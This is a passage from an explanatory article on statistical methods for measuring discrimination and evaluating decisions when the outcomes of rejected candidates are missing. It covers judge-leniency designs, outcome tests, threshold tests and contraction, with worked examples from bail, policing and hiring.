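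We can roughly repeat the calculation using the citywide figures and the local linear estimates of risk. Judges released about 86% of white and 82% of Black defendants who would have complied, and about 59% and 53% of those who would not have. The weighted average of these gaps is 4.7 points, out of a raw gap of 7.2 points. The researchers' calculation, which compares cases from the same court and time, gives 4.2 points out of 6.8. This is the 62% in the table, which they describe as about two-thirds, and real differences in risk account for the rest of the gap.

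The higher the estimate of Black defendants' risk, the smaller the disparate impact. If the estimate for white defendants is right, Black defendants' average risk would have to be 51.6% for the disparate impact to vanish, which is close to the highest value the records allow, 53.6%. The researchers also calculated bounds without extending any curve. The disparate impact lies between 2 and 9 percentage points using the outcomes at a release rate of 80%, and between 4 and 7 using those at 90%. Both ranges are above zero, so the curve affects the estimated size of the disparate impact more than the conclusion that there is one.

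The adjustment for time and place is a weaker point because it assumes that a change of court or month affects every judge's results by the same amount. When the researchers let judges' results change differently over time, the estimates remained similar but became too imprecise to rule out zero. The outcome could also be biased. If police are quicker to rearrest Black defendants who commit crimes, the method will overstate their risk and understate the disparate impact. Counting only failures to appear in court, which depend less on the police, gave similar results.

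Disparate impact can arise without prejudice. A judge who predicts risk as accurately as she can, and holds everyone to the same standard, may still release fewer compliers from the group with the higher average risk. Tests on marginal candidates, described later, are meant to separate the two. In the New York estimates, 87% of judges released white defendants at a higher rate than equally risky Black defendants.

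### Measuring bias in an algorithm's recommendations

The same method can measure the disparate impact of a procedure nobody has used yet. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, trained a model on the released New York defendants to predict misconduct from their charges and criminal histories, but not race. They then had it recommend release for the 73% of all defendants with the lowest predicted risk, matching the judges' overall release rate.

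The analyst can count the people a judge released who then committed misconduct, but she can't do the same for an algorithm, because judges detained some of the people it would release. The researchers therefore also had to estimate, for each race, the share of all defendants whom the algorithm would recommend releasing and who would commit misconduct if released. They calculated this share among the people each judge released, plotted it against the judge's release rate and extended the curve to a release rate of 100%, as they had for average risk.

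They estimated this share at 22.6% for white defendants and 21.3% for Black defendants. Dividing these shares by the average risks of 34.6% and 43.6% shows that the algorithm would release about 65% of the white defendants who would commit misconduct, but only 49% of the Black defendants who would. The gap among compliers was much smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Overall, the algorithm's disparate impact was 7.9 points, or 76% of its raw gap of 10.4 points. A simpler, regression-based model had a disparate impact of 6.7 points.

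An estimate from released defendants alone would have been 1.2 points lower than 7.9. Ignoring the missing outcomes would not have changed the main conclusion here, but nobody could have known that without estimating them.

### When decision-makers rank candidates differently

In the invented court, the lenient judge releases 15 more defendants per 100 than the middle judge and sees 5.25 more cases of misconduct. Dividing 5.25 by 15 seems to give a misconduct rate of 35% among the defendants on whom the two judges disagree.

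This calculation also assumes that all the judges rank defendants in the same order and differ only in how many they release, which economists call monotonicity. If this holds, the lenient judge releases everyone the middle judge would release, plus 15 more. If it doesn't, each judge releases some people the other would detain, and the difference between their totals reflects both groups.

Differences in skill alone can violate the assumption. Suppose one judge releases 75% of defendants but can't tell who is risky, and 22% of those she releases commit misconduct, or 16.5 per 100 defendants. A more skilled judge releases 80%, of whom 18% commit misconduct, or 14.4 per 100. The second judge releases 5 more people per 100 defendants, but 2.1 fewer cases of misconduct result. The same division, −2.1 / 5, gives a misconduct rate of −42%, which is impossible.

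*Leniency Designs*, a practical guide to these methods by Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), cites a study by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu in which differences in skill accounted for about 40% of the variation in radiologists' leniency, meaning how often they made a diagnosis. Suppose two radiologists each read 1,000 comparable X-rays, 100 of which show pneumonia. The first diagnoses pneumonia in 110 patients, 90 of whom have it. The second is less skilled and worries about missing cases, so he diagnoses it in 150, only 80 of whom have it. The second radiologist misses 20 cases and the first misses 10, which could not happen if they ranked patients alike, because the second diagnoses more patients.

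Extrapolating to full acceptance does not require a common ranking. Suppose each judge arranges defendants from the safest-looking to the riskiest-looking, and their true risk rises steadily along this order by a total of c. A skilled judge has a high c, and a judge who guesses has a c of zero. If the average risk is μ and the judge releases a share r, the misconduct rate among those released is

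μ − c(1 − r)/2.

At full release, r is 1 and the second term is zero, so every judge would see the same rate, μ, whatever their skill. The invented court fits this formula with μ = 0.22 and c = 0.4 for all three judges. If skill varies but is unrelated to leniency, judges will scatter around the line, but with enough of them the line will still reach μ at full release.

Extrapolating with a straight line goes wrong when skill changes with leniency. Suppose c is 0.4 for the strict judge, 0.3 for the middle one and 0.2 for the lenient one. The judges then see misconduct rates of 14%, 18.25% and 21%. A straight line predicts 23.6% at full release, but the true rate is 22%, which a quadratic curve gives exactly. Arnold and colleagues give this as a reason to try several curves. They also found strong evidence that New York judges did not share a common ranking, since judges with similar release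 rates saw quite different misconduct rates.

Many studies instead use differences in leniency to estimate how a decision affects people's later lives, and these usually do need some version of the assumption. A weaker version is often enough. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues explain that, for each candidate, the decision-makers who would accept that candidate need only be more lenient, on average, than those who would reject them. They also cite work by Sigstad on courts where several judges decide the same case, so their disagreements can be observed. The judges often violated the strict assumption, but not badly enough to distort the estimates much.

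### Learning a predictor from several decision-makers

So far the target has been a group average. But a firm that wants to score new applicants needs the chance of success for each combination of recorded traits. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, by Chen, Li and Mao, gives the conditions under which random assignment to decision-makers is enough to determine that chance.

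It isn't enough on its own. For an exact answer, the researchers need a condition on the unrecorded information U. Among candidates with the same recorded traits, U may affect how much the choice of decision-maker changes a candidate's chance of acceptance, and U may predict the outcome, but these two effects must be uncorrelated. In other words, the candidates whose fate depends most on whom they meet must be typical in true ability. If the condition holds, the chance that a candidate with traits X has Y* = 1 is

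Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X),

where Z identifies the decision-maker. With two decision-makers, this is the difference between the numbers of accepted candidates with Y = 1, divided by the difference between the numbers accepted.

The researchers give three cases in which the condition holds:

1. The recorded traits contain everything needed to predict the outcome.
2. The unrecorded information that influences decisions is independent of the unrecorded information that influences outcomes.
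3. Every decision-maker responds to U in the same way, and a more lenient one simply adds the same number of percentage points to everyone's chance.

As an example of the third case, suppose half of the defendants are calm in court and have a misconduct rate of 10%, and the other half are evasive and have a rate of 34%. One judge releases 90% of the calm defendants and 60% of the evasive ones, and a stricter judge releases 70% and 40%. Per 100 defendants, the first judge releases 20 more people and sees 4.4 more cases of misconduct. Dividing 4.4 by 20 gives 22%, which is the true average misconduct rate for all defendants.

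Judges who release everyone below some level of apparent risk do not behave this way, because they disagree mostly about people near the cutoff, who are riskier than average. In the invented court, comparing the strict and lenient judges gives an estimated average risk of (0.18 − 0.084)/(0.90 − 0.60) = 32%. The worst-case bounds cap average risk at 28%, so the condition must be false there. Chen, Li and Mao accept that the condition will often be too strong.

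Without the condition, the researchers derive bounds. For each combination of traits, each decision-maker's records give a worst-case range, and the true value must lie in all of these ranges. The lower bound is therefore the highest of the lower limits, and the upper bound is the lowest of the upper limits. For the invented court, this gives the range of 18% to 28%. They prove that no narrower range is possible without further assumptions. If the court could safely assume that nobody's risk exceeds 60%, regardless of what the judges saw, the upper bound would fall to 24%.

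They then train a classifier to minimise its worst possible error within the bounds. If the bounds put a kind of applicant's chance of success between 40% and 80%, the classifier should predict success, because the range extends further above 50% than below it. If the range is 45–55%, the possible errors balance, so these applicants don't affect the training.

The researchers tested both methods on 10,459 approved home loan applications with known outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers, assigned applications to them at random and hid the outcomes of the applications that these officers rejected. The officers' decisions also depended on a hidden trait related to repayment. The new methods improved more on a model trained only on the accepted loans as this trait's influence grew. The method based on bounds outperformed the exact method even when the condition for exact recovery held. The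 researchers suggest that the exact method was unstable because its formula divides one estimate by another. The denominator will be especially small for applicants on whom all the officers agree.

### Checking a study that relies on leniency

A reader can first check how the organisation assigned its cases. The study should identify the groups within which assignment was close to random, and compare decision-makers only within those groups. The US Patent Office, for example, sends each application to a specialist unit, where assignment to examiners is effectively random. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues reanalysed 32,514 patent applications, comparing examiners within the same unit and year. A comparison across units would have mixed differences in examiners' leniency with differences in how easy each technology is to patent.

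Traits that were fixed before assignment should then be unrelated to leniency. In the patent data, seven of eight such traits had no statistically significant relationship with leniency at the 5% level, and the relationships were also small. Their size matters because a small study can miss a real relationship when its estimates are imprecise. This test can't check unrecorded traits, so it can support an account of how assignment worked but not replace it.

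It also helps to check whether decision-makers influence anything besides who is accepted. Patent examiners control how long a review takes as well as its result, and a quick answer might help a firm even if it is a refusal, so researchers can test whether lenient examiners are also faster. In hiring, the same problem arises when an interviewer goes on to manage the people she hires, because she may then affect their performance.

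Estimates for decision-makers with few cases are noisy. If a judge releases defendants in 75 of 100 cases, the release rate has a standard error of about 4 points, and the misconduct rate among those released is about as uncertain. Noise in the release rates tends to flatten the curve. Arnold and colleagues excluded judges with fewer than 100 cases and found that correcting for the remaining noise made little difference. Studies of a decision's effects should leave out each case when measuring the leniency of its own decision-maker. Otherwise, the estimate is biased towards a simple comparison of accepted and rejected people and looks more precise than it is.

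Readers can judge the extrapolation from the most lenient decision-makers to accepting everyone by checking those decision-makers' acceptance rate, the results from several curves, and the bounds without any curve. Some of the apparent leniency may come from statistical adjustment. In New York, a judge with an adjusted release rate above 90% may have actually released a smaller share of defendants, but in courts or periods with riskier defendants.

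If a study assumes that decision-makers all rank candidates in the same order, researchers can check whether those who accept the same share of candidates see similar outcomes, and whether those who are more lenient overall are more lenient towards every type of candidate. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the ranking is shared. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) simulates violations that an earlier statistical test would miss unless the analyst chose a strict value for one of its settings.

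The most direct way to check the curve is to extend it for something already known about everyone and compare the result with the true average. Arnold and colleagues used recorded traits to predict misconduct for all defendants, including those in detention. They then extended the curves as before, using only the predictions for released defendants. The local linear estimate for Black defendants matched the true average of the predictions to within its margin of error, and the estimate for white defendants fell just outside. This tests the curve only for the part of risk that recorded traits can predict, but failing the test would make the method hard to trust for the rest.

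## Testing for bias with the outcomes of the accepted

Sometimes a firm only wants to know whether it held one group to a higher standard than another. The economist Gary Becker proposed a test that uses the outcomes of accepted candidates, without estimating how the rejected would have done. If the accepted members of one group do better, that group probably faced a higher standard. For example, if a lender approves only the safest applicants from a minority group but takes ordinary risks on everyone else, its minority borrowers should repay more often than its other borrowers.

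Economists call this an outcome test. It looks more reliable than comparing acceptance rates, which could differ just because fewer members of a weaker group meet a fair standard. Becker argued that those who do meet it should succeed as often as anyone else who does.

### Why averages mislead

Becker's argument works for people who only just clear the bar, but not for averages. Suppose a firm hires every applicant with at least a 50% chance of success. Half of its hires from group A have a 90% chance and half have a 55% chance. In group B, half have a 60% chance and half have a 55% chance. On average, 72.5% of the hires from A succeed and 57.5% of those from B. Both groups faced the same bar, but the outcome test would suggest that A faced a higher one, because A had more applicants who were far above it.

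This problem is called infra-marginality. Moving the bar slightly changes the decision only for candidates close to it, but the average outcome of those accepted also includes people who would have cleared almost any bar.

Infra-marginality can hide real bias too. If the firm raised the hiring threshold for B to 58%, it would no longer hire the B candidates with a 55% chance of success, and the remaining B hires would succeed 60% of the time. That is still well below A's 72.5%, so the test would indicate bias against A when the firm was biased against B.

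The firm could avoid the problem by comparing the weakest people it hired from each group. But it knows only who succeeded, not what each person's chances were, so it can't easily tell who the weakest were.

### Estimating the bars with a model

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, proposed a "threshold test" that jointly estimates each group's bar and the distribution of chances within the group. They applied it to police searches of drivers, where the "accepted" are the drivers searched and the outcome is whether police find contraband such as drugs or weapons. Being searched is unwelcome, so a lower bar means worse treatment.

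Their model has three steps:

1. An officer stops a driver and judges the probability, p, that the driver has contraband. These probabilities follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), whose mean and spread depend on the driver's race and the police department.
2. The officer searches the driver if p is at least t, the department's bar for that race.
3. The search finds contraband with probability p.

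The share of drivers searched is the area under the curve above t, and the success rate of searches is the average p among drivers above t. This gives two known rates for each race in each department, but three unknowns: the mean, the spread and the bar t.

In an invented example from Simoiu and colleagues, police search 71% of red drivers and find contraband in 39% of those searches. They search 64% of blue drivers and find it in 44%. These figures would arise if police searched red drivers who seemed at least 30% likely to have contraband and blue drivers who seemed at least 35% likely, which would be bias against red drivers. But the same figures would arise if the bar were 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which would be bias against blue drivers, provided police found it easier to tell which blue drivers had contraband.

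To choose between such accounts, the researchers assumed that moving from one department to another shifts the mean by the same amount for every race, on a logistic scale, and multiplies the parameter that controls the spread by the same factor. With 100 departments and four races, this leaves 606 unknowns and 800 known rates. They also made assumptions about how much departments are likely to differ. A firm that compared only two groups across D branches would have 4D + 2 unknowns and 4D known rates, so it would depend heavily on assumptions about how much branches differ, however many branches it had.

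The data covered 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Driver's race | Share searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The estimates suggest that police searched Black and Hispanic drivers on much weaker suspicion than white drivers. In Raleigh, the simple outcome test suggested bias against white drivers, because searches of Black drivers succeeded more often (16% against 13%). The model reversed this result. Its estimated threshold for a search was a 6% chance of finding contraband for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. Under the model, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often because a larger number of Black drivers were very likely to have contraband.

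These results depend heavily on the assumed distributions. The fitted model reproduced the actual search rates almost perfectly, but both accounts of the red and blue drivers also reproduce the search rates in that example, so a close fit doesn't show which account is right. Simoiu and colleagues put the bar for white drivers between 14% and 16% with 95% probability, but they calculated that range assuming the form of the model was correct. Sharad Goel, who helped create both tests, later wrote with Gaebler in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) that the threshold test is sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not identify its estimates.

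Some of the checks are reassuring. The bars for Black and Hispanic drivers stayed below those for white drivers when the researchers split the data by year, time of day, age or sex. When they replaced race with the day of the week or the season, the bars differed only slightly, as they should. But police might have legitimate reasons for different bars, such as suspecting more serious crimes, and the data did not record which crime an officer suspected.

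### Requiring two comparisons to agree

Gaebler and Goel's own test doesn't need a model of this kind. It supports a finding of bias against group B only if the firm accepts a smaller share of B and B's accepted members succeed more often. Either difference alone could arise without bias, but under one condition the two can't occur together unless there is bias.

The condition requires that, among all applicants with a chance of success r, the share belonging to group B either never falls or never rises as r increases. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property because it means that the ratio of the two groups' distributions, f_B(r)/f_A(r), moves in only one direction.

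To see why this is enough, suppose B's bar is no higher than A's. The condition makes one of the groups stronger throughout.

- If B is stronger, a larger share of B than of A would clear A's bar. B's own bar is no higher, so the firm accepts at least as large a share of B.
- If A is stronger, its members above any given bar do at least as well on average as B's members above the same bar. Lowering the bar for B only lets in weaker people, so B's hires do no better than A's.

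Neither case gives B both a lower acceptance rate and a higher success rate, so a firm that finds both must have set a higher bar for B.

The condition can fail if one group is much easier to judge than the other. In a counterexample from Gaebler and Goel, a lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay. Chances of repaying vary more within the second group, so the test would wrongly indicate bias against it.

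The researchers checked the condition with data on lending, law school applicants, defendants awaiting trial and police stops, and found that it roughly held. The check is imperfect because they had to estimate people's chances from incomplete records, and for loans they had outcomes only for approved applicants. In simulations based on these data, the combined test was almost always right when it was conclusive. The ordinary outcome test often indicated bias against the group that the simulated decision-makers had favoured.

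They then applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 Californian agencies in 2022. It indicated bias against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive in nearly all the others.

The drawback of this reliability is that the test is often inconclusive. The hiring firm accepted 40% of group A and 20% of group B, and 80% of the hires from each group succeeded. Because B's hires did no better than A's, the test is inconclusive here, even though one of the two accounts of group B involved a very harsh evaluator.

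An example from academic publishing shows how the second comparison can prevent a false finding of bias. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) adapted the test to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. The study covered 10,416 borderline submissions from 2019 to 2025, where a senior reviewer called an area chair largely made the decision. Among accepted papers with the same review scores, those from outside Western, rich and democratic countries later received more citations. An ordinary outcome test would therefore suggest that they had faced a higher bar. But area chairs had accepted such papers slightly more often than others with the same scores, so the two comparisons gave conflicting results.

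For papers with no author from a top-25 institution, the disagreement was in the opposite direction. Chairs accepted them 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often at the same scores, but these papers later received fewer citations, whether or not the conference had accepted them. The chairs may still have been biased, because famous institutions may attract citations whatever the quality of the work, which would make citations a biased measure of quality. The acceptance gap was also 3.4 points for papers whose authors the chairs could have identified from an online preprint, and only 0.2 points for the rest. Chairs may have used a famous institution as a sign of quality, and an outcome test would not detect this if they did so accurately.

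### Comparing marginal candidates

A more direct solution to infra-marginality is to compare only the outcomes of marginal candidates. One way to find these candidates is to use differences in leniency, such as those between a strict judge and a lenient one when a court assigns defendants to them at random.

| Per 100 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge: releases | 70 | 60 |
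| Strict judge: cases of misconduct | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Lenient judge: releases | 80 | 70 |
| Lenient judge: cases of misconduct | 15.2 | 13.3 |
| Extra cases ÷ extra releases | 4.0 ÷ 10 = 40% | 2.5 ÷ 10 = 25% |

At the margin, the judges accept a 40% risk of misconduct from white defendants but only a 25% risk from Black defendants. Yet the average misconduct rates among released defendants suggest no bias, or a slight bias against white defendants. For the strict judge, the rates are 16% for white defendants and 18% for Black defendants. For the lenient judge, both are 19%.

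The calculation assumes monotonicity, the common ranking described earlier, but only among defendants of the same race. It also treats all ten extra defendants as marginal, though they lie somewhere between the two judges' bars. This second problem mostly disappears when there are many judges whose leniency differs only slightly.

*Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) used this approach in Miami and Philadelphia. The researchers measured each judge's leniency separately for white and Black defendants, to allow for judges who were lenient towards one group and strict towards the other. Marginal white defendants were 22 to 23 percentage points more likely to be rearrested before their case ended than marginal Black defendants. The researchers calculated that the limited number of judges could distort one of their two estimates by at most 1.1 percentage points. An ordinary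 comparison of averages pointed, if anything, to bias against white defendants.

They also tried an older test by Knowles, Persico and Todd, which avoids the problem of infra-marginality by assuming that people adjust their behavior to how they expect to be treated until everyone of the same race is equally risky. The average person of each race is then as risky as the marginal one. That test showed no bias in the same data, which suggests that the result depends heavily on this assumption.

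Nicolás Grau and Damián Vergara proposed another way to find marginal candidates, which can work with a single decision-maker. An analyst predicts each candidate's chance of acceptance from recorded traits, then treats those accepted despite a low predicted chance as marginal. In Heckman's model, described earlier, accepted candidates with a 90% predicted chance are on average 1.5 standard deviations above the bar, those with a 50% chance are 0.8 above it, and those with a 2% chance are only 0.4 above it. The last group must have had some unrecorded advantage, but probably one just large enough to get them accepted. This reasoning fails if some unrecorded advantages are overwhelming. For example, the owner's nephew may have a low predicted chance because of a poor CV, yet never have been close to rejection.

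*Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System* (Domínguez, Grau and Vergara, 2022) applied this kind of outcome test to pretrial release in Chile. Judges were 8.6 percentage points less likely to release immigrants than Chileans with similar recorded traits. The gap was 13.2 points among defendants with no previous prosecution in Chile, but only 1.9 points among those with one. Judges can't see criminal records from other countries, and they seem to have assumed that immigrants with clean Chilean records had offended elsewhere. The outcome test indicated that accurate inference could not explain the pattern.

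### Taste or mistaken belief

A difference at the margin doesn't show why the decision-maker treated the groups differently. Suppose one manager judges everyone's chances correctly but dislikes group B, so she requires at least a 50% chance of success from A applicants and at least 60% from B applicants. Another manager has no such dislike and requires 50% from everyone, but he underestimates every B applicant's chance by 10 percentage points. The two managers hire the same people. Economists call the first case taste-based discrimination, while the second results from a mistaken belief. Arnold and colleagues show that models of the two predict the same gap at the margin, and a mixture of both could also produce it.

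Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, found that the analyst can sometimes learn more from how marginal outcomes change with the acceptance rate. If a manager ranks applicants accurately within a group, each further hire from that group should be slightly less likely to succeed than the one before.

| | Marginal hires do equally well in A and B | Marginal hires do better in one group |
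|---|---|---|
| Success falls steadily as the manager hires more | Accurate predictions and one bar | Accurate predictions and different bars |
| Success does not fall steadily | Mistaken beliefs, or some other aim | Mistaken beliefs, or some other aim |

The table gives the simplest explanation that fits the manager's decisions, but that explanation may not be the true one. The manager who underestimates everyone in B by 10 points still ranks B's applicants correctly, so he would appear in the top right cell, as if he had a taste for discrimination. The slope can therefore reveal some mistaken beliefs, but it can't prove that a manager dislikes B.

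For that reason, Arnold and colleagues looked for other clues to why the bail judges were biased. Both white and Black judges were biased against Black defendants, which is hard to explain by racial hostility. The bias was larger among inexperienced judges, who are more likely to make errors. There was no bias against Hispanic defendants, but Black defendants, unlike Hispanic ones, were clearly over-represented among those with the highest predicted risk. The researchers propose that judges exaggerated this real difference into a stereotype, but they describe the evidence as suggestive. Knowing the cause would help a court choose a remedy, since accurate risk estimates might correct a mistaken belief but not a dislike.

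### Why accurate use of group averages passes the test

Hull defines racial bias as a departure from accurate statistical discrimination, which is the use of race along with other information to make the best possible prediction. A decision-maker who predicts this way and holds everyone to the same bar will pass the marginal outcome test, even though she treats similar people of different races differently.

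Suppose true ability averages 60 in group A and 50 in group B, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. An interview gives a noisy measure of ability, S, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 10. The best prediction then gives equal weight to the interview and the group average:

expected ability = ½ × group average + ½ × S.

A firm that hires everyone with an expected ability of at least 65 will require an interview score of 70 from A and 80 from B. The marginal hires in both groups have an average ability of 65, so the test finds no gap. But an applicant whose true ability is 70 has a 50% chance of getting the job if they are from A and a 16% chance if they are from B.

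The measure of disparate impact described earlier does count this kind of difference. Arnold and colleagues applied it to bail decisions in New York. They warn that outcome tests can't rule out every violation of US anti-discrimination law, because these tests miss accurate statistical discrimination.

Outcome tests can also fail to detect bias when decisions are random. Hull describes Feigenberg and Miller's study of Texas traffic stops, in which a typical state trooper seemed to choose whom to search more or less at random among drivers with similar recorded traits, but searched minority drivers more often. The marginal outcomes did not reveal this unequal treatment because, if a trooper searches at random, the next driver searched is as likely to have contraband as the average driver of that race, however many the trooper searches.

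### When the bar depends on other traits

Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020) prove in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* that marginal outcomes can be misleading about bias even if the analyst knows them perfectly, because the bar for acceptance may depend on traits other than race.

Suppose a judge accepts up to a 40% risk from defendants with young children, to avoid breaking up families, and up to a 20% risk from everyone else. If parents make up three-quarters of her marginal white defendants but only a quarter of her marginal Black defendants, the average risk among marginal defendants is 35% for white defendants and 25% for Black defendants. The test would indicate bias against Black defendants, though her rule ignores race. This can happen even if parents are equally common in both groups, because the result depends on how many of them are close to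 her threshold.

The same problem can hide real bias or make it appear to run in the opposite direction. Suppose the judge sets both bars 5 points lower for Black defendants, but three-quarters of her marginal Black defendants are parents and a quarter of her marginal white ones are. The average risk is then 30% for marginal Black defendants and 25% for marginal white ones, so the test would point to bias against white defendants.

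Canay and colleagues show that the test works if the bar depends only on the decision-maker, the group and traits that the analyst has recorded and adjusted for. They think this may reasonably describe loan officers, who have a clear objective and detailed data. It is less plausible for a college, which may care about future donations as well as grades.

There have been two main replies. Canay and colleagues report that Arnold, Dobbie and Yang issued a correction that changed their definition of bias. They had called a judge biased if she set a stricter bar for Black defendants than for otherwise identical white defendants. The new definition compares the bars for her marginal white and marginal Black defendants, who may differ in other ways. The test is valid under this definition, but it would count the judge who favours parents as racially biased. Arnold and colleagues had also reweighted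 Black defendants to match white ones on recorded traits, and found almost the same gap. Reweighting helps with differences in recorded traits, but not in traits that only the judge could see.

Hull replies that an analyst doesn't need to know what information the judge had. The judge is biased, by Hull's definition, if no set of information, used accurately, could explain her decisions as an attempt to minimise misconduct, which is the case if marginal outcomes differ by race. A judge who overlooks some evidence but uses the rest accurately and fairly is therefore not biased. But the leniency towards parents would count as racial bias under this definition too, since keeping families together is not part of the aim that Hull assigns to the judge.

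The disagreement is therefore mostly about what to call the gap. In the two-judge court, detaining one more marginal white defendant and releasing one more marginal Black defendant would reduce expected misconduct by 0.15 cases, whatever the judges' motives. That is a good reason to reconsider their decisions if misconduct is all that should matter. An analyst would also have to rule out other reasons for the difference before accusing the judges of racial prejudice.

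### From a test result to corrected scores

Gaebler and Goel's test gives at most the sign of the bias. Larger gaps in acceptance and success rates probably mean greater bias, but measuring its size would require further assumptions. The threshold test estimates each group's bar, but the estimates are only as reliable as the assumed distributions. The marginal outcome test gives a bias parameter if the analyst has measured the marginal outcomes correctly and Canay and colleagues' condition holds. The gap between the groups' marginal outcomes then equals the difference between their bars, whether that difference comes from taste, mistaken belief or other costs that differ by group. If the condition fails, the gap may even have the wrong sign as a measure of unequal treatment of otherwise identical people.

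Even with an accurate bias parameter of this kind, the firm would not know how to correct its old scores. Suppose it learns that it required a 60% chance of success from applicants from B and 50% from those from A. It must convert these 10 percentage points into points on its scoring scale. The correction is 20 points if each point on the score raises the chance of success by half a percentage point, but only 10 if each raises it by a full percentage point. The firm also has to assume that the penalty near the bar applies to all other applicants from B, but an evaluator might be harsh on borderline applicants and fair to outstanding ones.

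No fixed correction will work if the bias affected only some members of a group. In the earlier example, the harsh evaluator marked down half of B's strong applicants from 70 points to 50. Adding 20 points to every B applicant with a score of 50 would restore the scores of those 100 people, but it would also raise 300 weak applicants to 70. The firm could not detect this problem from its hires' outcomes, because hires from A and B succeeded equally often, and so would the marginal hires if it had taken slightly fewer people with 70 points. If the firm had hired some applicants with 50 points at random, it would have seen a difference, with 35% of those from B succeeding compared with 20% of those from A.

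## Comparing two selection procedures when some outcomes are missing

A firm deciding whether to replace its interviewers with an algorithm needs to know which would choose better, not how able every applicant is. Some of what the firm can't observe affects both procedures equally and drops out of the comparison, so it can sometimes measure the difference between them without knowing how good either one is.

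### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues designed contraction, the method they proposed in *The Selective Labels Problem*, to compare an algorithm with human decision-makers without guessing any missing outcomes. If the algorithm only rejects people whom a lenient decision-maker accepted, the analyst already knows how all of them turned out. The method has four steps:

1. Take all the cases that the most lenient decision-maker accepted.
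2. Rank them by the algorithm's predicted risk.
3. Drop the riskiest until the number left, as a share of all her cases, equals the acceptance rate of a stricter decision-maker.
4. Count the failures among those left, and compare them with the stricter decision-maker's failures, each as a share of all the cases that person handled.

In the invented court from earlier, the judges release 60%, 75% and 90% of defendants. Suppose each judge hears 2,000 cases. The most lenient judge releases 1,800 people, and 360 of them commit misconduct. Suppose half of the 300 the algorithm rates riskiest among those released commit misconduct, as do 30% of the next 300.

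| Release rate | Misconduct, actual judge | Misconduct, lenient judge's releases after the algorithm's cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 360 | 360 |
| 75% | 255 | 210 |
| 60% | 168 | 120 |

At a release rate of 75%, the algorithm's cuts lead to 45 fewer cases of misconduct than the middle judge's decisions. Both procedures release 1,500 people, so the algorithm also releases 45 more people who comply. It is therefore better however the court weighs public safety against unnecessary detention.

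Like the earlier methods based on leniency, contraction requires random assignment of cases and the exclusion restriction. It doesn't require outcomes to be missing at random, or the judges to rank defendants in the same order.

The procedure in the last column, however, combines the lenient judge's decisions with the algorithm's. She has already detained 200 people, perhaps because of something she noticed in court, and the algorithm chooses only from the rest. Suppose that, working alone at a release rate of 75%, the algorithm would release 80 of those 200 and detain 80 more of the people she released, 28 of whom committed misconduct. The known misconduct would fall from 210 to 182, and the 80 new releases would add between 0 and 80, for a total of 182 to 262. The algorithm would do worse than the middle judge only if at least 74 of the 80 would have committed misconduct. That seems unlikely,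 but contraction can't rule it out. This uncertainty shrinks as the algorithm agrees more closely with the lenient judge about whom to detain.

Contraction cannot assess any acceptance rate above that of the most lenient decision-maker. To reach 95%, this court would have to release people whom the lenient judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The analyst would have to extrapolate, as in the studies of leniency described earlier. This is a serious restriction for selective organisations. If a firm's most lenient interviewer hires 40% of applicants, contraction can't show what an algorithm that hired 50% would achieve.

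Relying on one person's cases also makes the results noisy. With 2,000 cases per judge, the difference of 45 has a standard error of about 20. With 500 cases each, the same proportional difference could easily arise by chance. Analysts can reduce the noise by pooling cases from several lenient decision-makers, though this slightly lowers the maximum acceptance rate.

### Bail decisions and predicted risk in New York

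The best-known use of this idea is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. They studied about 758,000 New York City defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of them, and about 15% of those released failed to appear in court. State law required judges to consider only this risk, so the researchers used failure to appear as their main outcome. They trained a model made of many decision trees to predict it from defendants' charges, criminal records and ages.

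The researchers divided the judges into five groups by leniency and started with the people whom the most lenient group had released. Stricter judges had detained more people, though not always the next riskiest, and had fewer failures to appear. The algorithm could have achieved the same reduction with about half as many extra detentions by detaining people in order of predicted risk.

They also simulated a policy in which the algorithm made every decision. It could have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or reduced detention by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. These are the study's most quoted figures, but the evidence for them is weaker than for the contraction results, because the simulated policy releases some people whom judges had detained. The researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar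 recorded traits.

That amounts to assuming that outcomes are missing at random, although judges may have seen signs of risk that are not in the data. Contraction avoids this problem because it uses only known outcomes. The researchers also repeated the simulation on the assumption that detained people were riskier than their records suggested, which reduced the gains but did not eliminate them. Finally, they examined the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk. Judges released nearly half of them, and 56% of those released failed to appear. That figure should have been much lower if judges had been identifying the few who were low risk despite their predictions.

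Arnold and colleagues' estimates for New York, described earlier, suggest that detained defendants were much riskier than released ones, which is a reason for caution about the largest figures. Recorded traits may explain much of that difference, and the estimates also count new arrests as misconduct. But the claim that New York could have cut detention by 41.9% depends entirely on how defendants whom judges detained would have behaved if released.

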